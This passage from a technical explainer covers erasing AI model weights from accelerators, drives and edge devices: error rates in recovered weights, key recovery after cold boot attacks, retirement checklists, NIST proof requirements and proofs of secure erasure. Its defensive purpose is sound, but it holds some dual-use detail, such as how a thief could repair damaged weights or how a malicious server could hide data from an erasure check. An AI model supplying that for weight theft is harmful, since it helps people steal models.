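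After that repair, the remaining errors would be in the other 11 bits. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, about 0.4 percent of the weights would have the wrong sign or be off by a modest factor, and about 0.7 percent would have an error in the fraction. These figures are calculated and don't measure how well the repaired model would work. The pattern varies between models, since one with many very small weights would have more 0s in those exponent bits.

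Attackers have used the same approach on other leaks. *CacheOut* (2020) describes an attack that extracted the weights of a network from an Intel processor, along with a lot of noise. The network had only 376 weights, and the attackers raised their accuracy to 96.1 percent by using the storage format and the fact that weights tend to be small.

The damage also depends on the direction of the errors. In DeepFreeze, a 1 was 30 times as likely to become a 0 as a 0 was to become a 1. Changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 makes the weight smaller, so the error can't exceed the weight's original size. Experiments that flip bits at random probably overstate the damage from a cold boot attack on memory like this, because they also turn 0s into 1s, which can produce enormous values. The damage would be worse in memory whose cells decay towards 1.

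### Random errors in language models

Without repair, language models with 16-bit weights can fail at very low error rates. Ko and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B had lost some accuracy at one wrong bit in 10 billion and, at one in a billion, could only guess. However, they put errors in the activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) as well as the weights. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B, in the same study, had about 156 billion activations in the test and only a billion weights, so nearly all of its errors were in activations. A thief running a stolen copy on undamaged hardware would calculate the activations without those errors.

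In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) put errors only in the weights. They tested models with 1 to 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems. In mathematics, the models first made reasoning mistakes while still writing fluently. At higher error rates, some answers mixed languages or stopped early, and eventually the output became meaningless. The change was abrupt in programming, where all of the corrupted answers were meaningless above one wrong bit in a billion, or about 110 errors in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights.

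8-bit integer weights have no exponent bits, so a single error can't make a weight extremely large. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small language model, with 0.03 percent of its weight bits wrong. Most of the 500 runs stayed close to normal, but 5.2 percent failed badly. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten 8-bit language models with up to 13 billion weights, at error rates of up to 12 percent. Without protection, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, reached one million, the top of the team's scale. That is worse than random guessing, since a model guessing evenly among 100,000 possible tokens would score 100,000.

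When each weight is stored as a single bit, an error can only reverse its sign. Gao and colleagues tested two one-bit versions of BERT, a language model, on classifying text. Accuracy dropped substantially only when at least about 2 to 5 percent of the bits were wrong. With 10 percent wrong, one version's accuracy fell from about 91 percent to between 50 and 66 percent, depending on the precision of its activations. Guessing would score 50 percent. The other version lost between 3.7 and 12 percentage points. The team left the scaling factors undamaged. Each factor sets the size of all the weights in a table, so an error in one could do far more harm.

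Larger models appear to withstand a given number of bit flips better. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), a 70-billion-weight model kept an accuracy of 0.584 after 5,000 bit flips, while a 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 0.048. This doesn't show that the larger model tolerates a higher error rate, because the smaller model's error rate was about 47 times as high if both used the same number format.

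None of these experiments shows how well a large language model would work after a thief had removed its impossible values. RangeGuard suggests that even a crude repair can help a lot. It stores a few check bits that record the approximate range of each value, and replaces a badly damaged value with a typical one from that range. Llama 3.2 1B stayed close to its normal accuracy with this protection when one bit in a million was wrong, but failed without it. A thief might not have those check bits, but could estimate a plausible range from the undamaged weights in the same layer. The failure of an unrepaired model therefore doesn't prove that the remaining data is safe to leave behind.

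### Missing layers

Losing whole sections of a model is different from having errors scattered through it. A transformer passes data through a series of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input:

output = input + α × correction

Normally α is 1. Setting it to 0 removes the block's contribution but still passes the input on to the next block, so a model can run with a block missing.

Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, use this property to repair models. They make each block's correction slightly stronger and weaker and measure how much the model's errors change. The change is usually much larger for a damaged block than for the others, so they can find it without an intact copy for comparison. They then reduce that block's α and report that this restored a substantial part of the lost performance in models of several sizes.

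This repair weakens only the damaged blocks and relies on the rest of the model being intact. The thief in the opening example would be missing 64 percent of the weights, and the BitFlipScope result gives little reason to expect a working model from what is left. The thief might start training from the surviving blocks, but would still need data and computing power, and it is unknown how much of either those blocks would save.

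How the operator divided the model across accelerators also affects what a thief can recover. If each accelerator held complete blocks, the thief might recover some of them whole. If each held half of every block, an interrupted overwrite could leave both halves of some blocks or only unmatched halves. An operator can't rely on either arrangement to make the surviving weights useless.

### Low-precision copies and adapters

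A low-precision copy stores each weight in fewer bits. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models for Code Generation on Low-Resource Language Benchmarks* (2024) tested five code-generation models. On average, they solved 43.1 percent of the problems at 8 bits per weight, 40.9 percent at 4 bits and 26.4 percent at 2 bits. Results at 2 bits varied widely, with one model solving none of the problems and another solving 39.5 percent.

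If an owner erases the example model's 140 GB original but misses a 35 GB version stored at 4 bits per weight, a thief could still get most of the model's ability, because the smaller version contains an approximation of every weight. Recovering 35 GB of the original file would not have the same result, since that portion contains only a quarter of the weights.

A thief who recovers a damaged 16-bit model and a damaged 4-bit version of it can also use each copy to help find and repair errors in the other. Even a rough value from the 4-bit copy would show if a weight in the 16-bit copy had the wrong sign or scale.

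Adapters are much smaller, so at a given error rate they contain fewer errors in total, but each error can affect more weights. In the earlier example, the device added the product *BA* to a 4,096-by-4,096 table of base weights. One wrong number in *B* changes a whole row of that product, and one in *A* changes a whole column, so either can affect 4,096 weights. The thief can still check *A* and *B* for impossible values before multiplying them. If the adapter is beyond repair, an intact base model still works without it.

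### Why encrypted weights are different

A thief needs the key to use even a perfect copy of encrypted weights. A thief who has it can decrypt whatever survived, but each wrong bit garbles the whole 128-bit unit that contains it, which holds eight 16-bit weights. If 0.1 percent of the bits are wrong, about 12 percent of the units would be garbled. At 1 percent, about 72 percent would be.

The key can survive much heavier damage than the weights. For speed, AES software commonly expands a 256-bit key into 1,920 bits and keeps the result in memory. The extra bits are computed from the original key by fixed rules, so an attacker can use them to correct errors. *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack* (Zimerman, Nachmani and Wolf, 2021) cites an earlier method that recovered 99.4 percent of keys after 65 percent of the 1s had decayed to 0s, assuming that no 0s had become 1s. The method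 recovered none at 70 percent decay. Zimerman and colleagues improved on such methods by combining a neural network with a program that searches for keys consistent with the rules.

A device that destroys a key therefore also has to overwrite the expanded version of that key in working memory. Waiting for the expanded version to fade is risky, because an attacker may still be able to reconstruct the key from it after more than half of its 1s have decayed to 0s, and the key decrypts every intact part of the encrypted model.

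## Carrying out and checking erasure at retirement

An owner who retires a device has the time and steady power supply that a tamper circuit lacks. The order of the steps still matters, because some destroy information or access that later steps require.

### An accelerator server

Suppose a server has eight accelerators with 80 GB of HBM each, 2 TB of host memory, and several self-encrypting drives, and has been running the 140 GB example model.

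1. *List the copies.* The July 2025 draft of NIST's guidelines suggests asking the vendor for a statement of volatility, a document about which of a machine's memories keep data. It warns that vendors describe volatility in different ways. The list should also cover by-products such as compiled engines, and the management controller, a small computer through which staff operate the server remotely.
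2. *Revoke access at the key server.* The key server stops issuing keys to this machine, so the machine can't reload the model after staff have wiped it. Staff shouldn't destroy the model's key yet, because other servers may be using it.
3. *Save what the owner must keep.* This includes security logs and anything under a legal hold, which is an order to preserve evidence for a court case. Staff copy the files elsewhere and check that the copies open. If the hold covers a drive itself, they remove the drive and lock it away.
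4. *Erase each memory.* The wiping program should run from a clean image loaded over the network, since the server's own operating system is on one of the drives.
5. *Check the results* and collect any signed reports from the drives and security chips.
6. *Put the security chip into its final state*, if nobody will use the hardware again.
7. *Record the work*, then release the server for reuse or destruction.

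The erasing takes little time compared with the rest of the work:

| Memory | Method | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 80 GB per accelerator | Overwrite at 3 TB per second | 0.03 seconds |
| Host memory, 2 TB | Overwrite at 200 GB per second, then unplug the server overnight | 10 seconds, plus the night |
| Drives | Destroy the media encryption keys, then erase the flash blocks | Seconds to minutes |
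| Management controller and network cards | Manufacturer's reset, then cancel their passwords and certificates | Minutes |

Using both cryptographic erase and block erase on the drives guards against the failure of either one. The block erase removes the data even if the drive has kept a copy of its key, and any pages the block erase misses contain only ciphertext. A drive too damaged to accept commands goes straight to destruction. The NIST draft treats a drive exchanged under warranty as having left the owner's control, so a broken drive shouldn't go back to its manufacturer with weights on it.

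Erasure certificates can't show that every drive was erased unless earlier records show how many drives there were. The NIST draft recommends recording each item of storage when it arrives, when it leaves the place where it was last used, and when it reaches the people who will erase it. If a company has 990 erasure certificates and knows that it bought 1,000 drives, it can look for the other ten. Without the purchase records, it could mistake the 990 certificates for a complete set.

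### An edge device in a customer's hands

In the earlier factory example, the licensor of the base model may never see the computer again and will have no technician there when it is switched off for the last time. The licensor therefore has to carry out and check the erasure through messages to the device and instructions to the customer.

The licensor first tells its key server to stop renewing the device's lease. The customer then copies out its inspection records, its adapter and the incident log. After that, the licensor sends a fresh random number and an erase command that works only on this device. The device destroys its keys, overwrites its working memory and restarts. It then returns a signed report that includes the random number, and the licensor closes the device's account.

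If no report arrives, the licensor can't tell whether the device is offline, broken or stolen, and should assume that the copy still exists. Giving every device its own key limits the damage, because a thief who extracts one device's key can't use it to open the files on the others. The licensor could also charge a deposit and refund it when a valid report arrives, which would give the customer a reason to connect the device one last time.

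A device with a dead processor can't report anything. Its flash still holds whatever was there when the processor failed, so the customer has to send the device back or destroy the flash chips. The contract should specify which of these the customer must do and who pays for it.

### Caliptra's Scrap state

Some chips have a built-in way to mark the end of their life. Caliptra, the security processor in L.O.C.K. drives, is also available to chip makers as part of a larger block called Caliptra Subsystem. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the subsystem's lifecycle controller records the chip's stage of life in fuses. The stage can only move forward, survives a reset, and determines which debugging connections work.

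| Stage | Use | Debugging access |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Factory checks | Alternates between open and locked |
| Manufacturing | The factory writes the chip's secrets | Partly open |
| Production | Normal service | Closed, unless someone proves they hold an authorised key |
| RMA | A chip withdrawn from service for return to its maker | Open |
| Scrap | Disposal | Lifecycle controller only |

A chip can enter Scrap from any other stage without a password. The hardware then zeroises the secrets in its fuses. In the reference design, these include the seed for the device's unique secret (64 bytes), eight seeds for L.O.C.K. hard erases (384 bytes), and space for further random values and the manufacturer's own secrets (544 bytes). Erasing these secrets, which total less than 1 kB, makes everything on a L.O.C.K. drive unreadable.

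The owner should collect the signed evidence of erasure before moving the chip to Scrap. Scrap destroys the secret that the chip's identity depends on, so afterwards the chip can no longer sign a report that matches its certificate. The debugging port still reaches the lifecycle controller, so a technician should be able to confirm that the chip is in Scrap, though without a signature.

A faulty chip returned for repair enters the RMA stage, which opens its debugging connections so that engineers can find the fault. CHIPS Alliance describes fuse zeroisation for the Scrap stage but not for RMA, so an owner who returns an accelerator that still contains working keys could give the repair centre access to them. Erasing the keys before the chip enters RMA avoids this.

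Scrap clears fuses but doesn't erase readable weights in HBM or unencrypted files in flash. A scrapped chip can't return to service, so an owner who wants to sell the hardware has to stop at an ordinary erase. The guide is advisory, and chip makers can use the Caliptra name without following it.

### Why cloud companies still destroy drives

Cloud companies could erase and sell most of their old drives, but Huffman and Prewitt describe destruction as the default policy. This reflects a lack of trust in drive firmware, which the companies can't inspect. The companies also own many drive models with different commands and faults. A rule to shred every drive is easy to teach, and a guard can check that staff have followed it.

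Destroying a drive also costs far less than a leaked model could. Suppose a used drive would sell for $100 and a leak would cost the model's owner $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4. Destroying the drive is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 780,000 chance that erasure fails and somebody exploits the failure. A company would find it hard to prove that its erasure is that reliable. Most drives in a cloud never hold anything so valuable, but a company that can't tell which ones did has to treat them all alike.

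At the same assumed price of $100 a drive, shredding 100,000 drives a year gives up $10 million in sales, plus the cost of shredding the drives and replacing those that still worked. It also produces electronic waste. The policy would be far more expensive for accelerators, because nobody can remove the HBM and sell the rest. Eight accelerators at a hypothetical $30,000 each cost $240,000 new. If they kept a quarter of their value, shredding them would destroy $60,000 worth of hardware to remove data that an overwrite and a night without power should erase.

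Shredding can also leave data behind. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a guide from the erasure-software company Blancco, reports that NIST now advises against shredding or pulverising media that held anything above the lowest security categories. Modern chips are so dense that a fragment can hold a lot of data. Jetico's *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, updated September 2026) gives a particle size of about 2 mm for destroying solid-state drives. Recent flash stores roughly 15 gigabits per square millimetre, so a fragment 2 mm square could hold about 7.5 GB. Reading it would be a major laboratory project, since cutting the chip breaks the wires that select its cells. One fragment would also seldom contain a continuous part of a model.

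Connolly adds that NIST still advises destruction for high-security media leaving an organisation, so the owner needs a more thorough method than an ordinary shredder, such as incineration. Destroying the encryption keys before the drive leaves the server room also helps. The fragments then contain only ciphertext, and a technician who steals the drive on the way to the shredder cannot read the data. The NIST draft recommends this combination for drives on their way to a sanitisation facility.

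### What NIST asks for as proof

NIST distinguishes *verification*, which means checking that the technique ran properly, from *validation*, which means judging whether the result protects the data well enough. To verify a clear or a purge by command, staff look at the tool's completion status, any errors and the health of the drive. To verify physical destruction, they inspect the remains. At validation, someone with the right authority accepts the result or orders another attempt with a different technique or a stronger method.

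An erasure can pass the first check but fail the second. BitRaser's summary of the final text gives the example of a simple overwrite that misses a solid-state drive's spare area. A result can also be rejected because part of the drive no longer responds or because someone used unapproved equipment.

BitRaser and Jetico both report that, under NIST's final guidelines, staff need not read back samples of a drive's contents after a clear or purge unless their organisation requires it. This matches the July draft. NIST asks for a certificate for each item, giving the manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and technique, the tool and its version, how staff verified the result, and the name and signature of the person responsible. For a device that held weights, the certificate could also list the models and the identifiers of the destroyed keys, so that an auditor could check on the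 key server whether those keys still exist.

These are guidelines for US federal agencies, which other organisations can adopt voluntarily. Relying on completion status is reasonable for a company that has already tested its drives and tools. Completion status is weak evidence for an untested model of drive, because one drive in Wei and colleagues' study reported success with all of its data intact.

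### Reading the memory back

Reading back a sample would have caught that drive within seconds. If a fraction *f* of the blocks still holds old data, the chance that *n* random reads find at least one of them is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 3,000 reads and *f* = 0.1 percent, which is a little under 1 GB on a 960 GB drive, the chance of finding a remnant is 95 percent. Larger remnants need far fewer reads. If the whole 140 GB example model survived, 20 reads would probably be enough. About 200 reads would give the same 95 percent chance for 14 GB, the tenth of the model that counts as a full model under RAND's cautious rule. A solid-state drive can do 3,000 reads in under a second, so there is little reason to skip the test even though NIST doesn't ask for it.

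The formula is much less helpful for keys. A key stored in a single 4 kB block takes up one of the drive's roughly 234 million blocks, so staff would need about 700 million reads for a 95 percent chance of finding it. They would do better to read the places where the software is known to store keys.

The tester also has to know what old data looks like. After an overwrite with zeros, any nonzero data is suspicious. After a cryptographic erase, the drive may return meaningless data, so the tester has to record some blocks before the erase and compare them afterwards. If they no longer match, the drive is no longer using the old key, although it could still have a copy of it.

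The main weakness is that the sample covers only addresses the host can read, which leaves out 139.5 GB of flash on the drive described earlier. Reading every visible address instead of 3,000 wouldn't check that flash either.

Checking the rest of the flash requires removing the chips and reading them directly. This ruins the drive, so a company can test only a few drives of each model and firmware version. Testing 30 drives gives about a 96 percent chance of catching a fault that affects one drive in ten, but would probably miss one that affects one in a thousand. The best time to test is before buying a large batch, when the company can still choose another model.

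### What a signed report depends on

A device can report on areas that the host can't read, as with the attested erase in L.O.C.K., and collecting signed reports from thousands of machines takes almost no effort. But the signature only proves who made the report, and the owner has to trust several other things before relying on what the report says.

For Caliptra, the factory gives each chip its secret seed, and an outside certificate authority signs the chip's identity. CHIPS Alliance wants the authority's signing key kept in a hardware security module on an isolated network, but its guide leaves factory security to other standards. An insider who could obtain certificates for fake chips could produce convincing reports of erasures that never happened.

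The check also requires that nobody has extracted the device's secret. Someone who had could answer the owner's challenge from another machine while the real device kept its weights. The owner should match the serial number in the report to the one on the hardware, although that wouldn't show whether the secret had been copied.

An erasure report from read-only code is harder to falsify than one from replaceable firmware, as with the two epoch keys in L.O.C.K. Uncompromised code can still produce a wrong report if its own hardware is faulty, for example if a block fails to erase but returns no error.

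Finally, the owner has to read the report narrowly. Even if it confirms that the key was erased, a second copy may remain on the key server, and readable weights may remain in HBM.

Owners may need to keep these reports for years in case someone later accuses them of a leak, so the signatures must stay hard to forge. Caliptra devices can have two identity certificates to meet this kind of need. One uses a 96-byte elliptic-curve signature, which a large quantum computer could forge. The other uses ML-DSA-87, a scheme designed to resist such computers, and its signature takes 4,627 bytes.

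### Proofs of secure erasure

It is possible to check a memory without trusting the device's software or any key inside it. The idea is to fill the memory so completely that no room is left for the old data. In a *proof of secure erasure*, a trusted computer called the verifier tests a device called the prover, which may be running malicious software:

1. The verifier generates random data as large as the prover's memory and sends it.
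2. The prover stores the data, overwriting whatever was there.
3. The verifier picks a block at random and asks for its contents.
4. The prover looks up the block and returns it.
5. The verifier repeats steps 3 and 4 many times, and accepts the proof only if every answer is right.

The data has to be random because random data can't be compressed. If the prover keeps *y* bits of its old contents, it has to fit the new data into *y* fewer bits than its full length. The chance that a random string can be compressed that much is at most 1 in 2^*y*. For a hidden 32-byte key, *y* is 256 and the chance is negligible. The prover therefore has to discard some of the new data, and it will eventually fail to answer a question.

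The more memory a prover hides, the sooner it is likely to fail. If it hides a fraction *f* of its memory, it passes *r* rounds with a probability of roughly (1 − *f*)^*r*, which is almost the same formula as for read-back sampling. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small device with 100 KB of memory, where the verifier needs 112 rounds to reduce the chance of missing 6 KB of malware to one in a thousand.

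This kind of proof comes from research on cheap connected devices, where the aim is to remove malware before installing new software. It shows that a memory has been filled with new data. It does not cover physical traces that a laboratory might recover afterwards, so the researchers distinguish it from data erasure. The difference may matter little for HBM, but flash still has the problems with charge traces and spare blocks described earlier.

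### The isolation assumption

A cheating prover could send the random data to an accomplice with plenty of storage, leave its own memory unchanged, and forward each question to the accomplice. Earlier protocols that used no special hardware ruled this out by assuming *isolation*, meaning the prover can communicate only with the verifier. In practice, someone has to jam the prover's radio signals or put it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks them.

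Bursuc and colleagues replace isolation with a time limit on each answer, and the verifier rejects any that arrive late. An accomplice may help the device before and after each round, but is assumed to be too far away to receive a question and return the answer in time. Bursuc and colleagues prove that three protocols are secure under this weaker assumption. The verifier still needs a separate way to confirm which device is answering, such as a visual check of the cable, because the protocols use no identities or shared keys.

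The first protocol sends random data as described above. The other two send less. In the second, the verifier sends a short seed, and the prover uses it to calculate a long series of values, each a hash of earlier ones. The prover fills its memory with a set of these values. The values depend on one another through long chains, so if the prover discards some of them, it can't recalculate them within the time limit. The third protocol is similar, but faster and somewhat less secure.

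The design of the chains determines how much memory the proof covers. Bursuc and colleagues note that the security proof for an earlier protocol of this type guaranteed the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. On an accelerator with 80 GB, that would be 2.5 GB. Their design covers nearly all of the memory, apart from the small area that the erasure program needs.

### The cost for 80 GB of HBM

Nobody in this research tested an AI accelerator, but the cost is easy to estimate. Filling the memory takes most of the time:

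| Way of filling 80 GB | Data sent | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random data over a link inside the server, 50 GB per second | 80 GB | 1.6 seconds |
| Random data over a 100-gigabit network | 80 GB | 6.4 seconds |
| Random data over a 10-gigabit network | 80 GB | 64 seconds |
| Values calculated from a seed, 10 billion hashes per second | Less than 1 kB | Perhaps 4 minutes |

The last figure is the least certain. 80 GB holds 2.5 billion 32-byte values. The number of hashes grows in proportion to *N* × (log₂ *N*)², where *N* is the number of stored values, which gives about 2.4 trillion. The real number could be several times larger because the formula omits a constant factor. The verifier also has to calculate the correct values for comparison. Sending the random data is probably quicker in a data centre, while sending the seed suits an edge device on a slow connection.

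The verifier's questions add very little time when the prover is hiding a large amount of data. To have a 99.9 percent chance of catching a prover that hides 8 GB, the verifier needs about 70 rounds. For 0.8 GB it needs about 700, which would take 7 milliseconds at 10 microseconds per round. A single 32-byte key would require some 17 billion rounds, or about two days, so the owner should revoke or replace keys instead of relying on this check.

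The time limit is harder to apply inside a server. Light travels 3 km in 10 microseconds, so the limit excludes help from a device in another city, but a neighboring accelerator or the host's memory can supply an answer in time. The verifier would have to disconnect them or fill all the memory at once, which for this server means 640 GB of HBM and 2 TB of host memory. Sending that much over a 100-gigabit network takes about three and a half minutes. Flash typically takes tens of microseconds to read, so the drives would be too slow to supply missing answers.

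### Hidden memory

A malicious server could also use its drives to keep the weights, by copying them there from HBM before the test begins. It could then fill the HBM as instructed and answer every question correctly, so the proof would be valid even though the weights were still in the server.

Every such protocol assumes that the declared memory size is correct. If the accelerator has 96 GB but reports only 80 GB, it can pass the test with 16 GB of old data intact, more than a tenth of the example model. Data could also be hidden in large caches, memory on network cards or a drive's spare area. The verifier can't find it by asking more questions, because the questions cover only the declared memory.

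The inspector therefore needs an inventory that doesn't come from the device, such as the manufacturer's design files or an X-ray of a few sample boards. Removing the drives before the test closes the largest gap. An owner checking its own server has an easier task, since it usually has no reason to suspect that the hardware contains secret memory. An ordinary overwrite and a read-back test would normally be enough for that owner, and the stronger proof is useful mainly when malware may have taken over the machine.

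### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

NIST's guidelines describe how to erase a device, but the owner can only do so if the manufacturer has provided a way. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, requires manufacturers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU to provide one. Where the requirement applies to a product, users must be able to remove all data and settings permanently, securely and easily. If users can transfer the data to another product, the transfer must be secure. The manufacturer must also supply instructions for taking the product out of service, including how to remove user data.

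The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, but the duties on data removal apply only from 11 December 2027. Products that reached the EU market before that date are exempt from the data removal duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Many edge devices and AI servers now in use will therefore be retired without ever being subject to those duties.

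The Act doesn't mention model weights or specify whether removed data must be unrecoverable by laboratory techniques. It also requires that users be able to reset a product to its original state, which could mean leaving the model in place if the device was sold with one. That might be enough for a customer, whose own adapter and data would be gone, but the developer of a licensed model would still need its own erase command and a contract that obliges the customer to run it.
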